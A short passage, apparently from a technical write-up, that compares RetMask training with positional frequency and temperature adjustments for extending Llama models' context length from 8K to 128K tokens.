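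RetMask training improved Llama's score by almost the same amount at 128K as at 8K. The model lost 9.63 points between the two lengths before training and 9.46 after, so RetMask made it somewhat better at using its input but barely reduced the added difficulty of long inputs. Wang and colleagues instead froze the weights of Llama-3-8B and changed only frequencies and temperatures, and their largest gain was at the longest length. Their YaRN baseline was weak, but the results still suggest that head quality and positional settings limit different things, and that the settings matter most near the end of an extended window.
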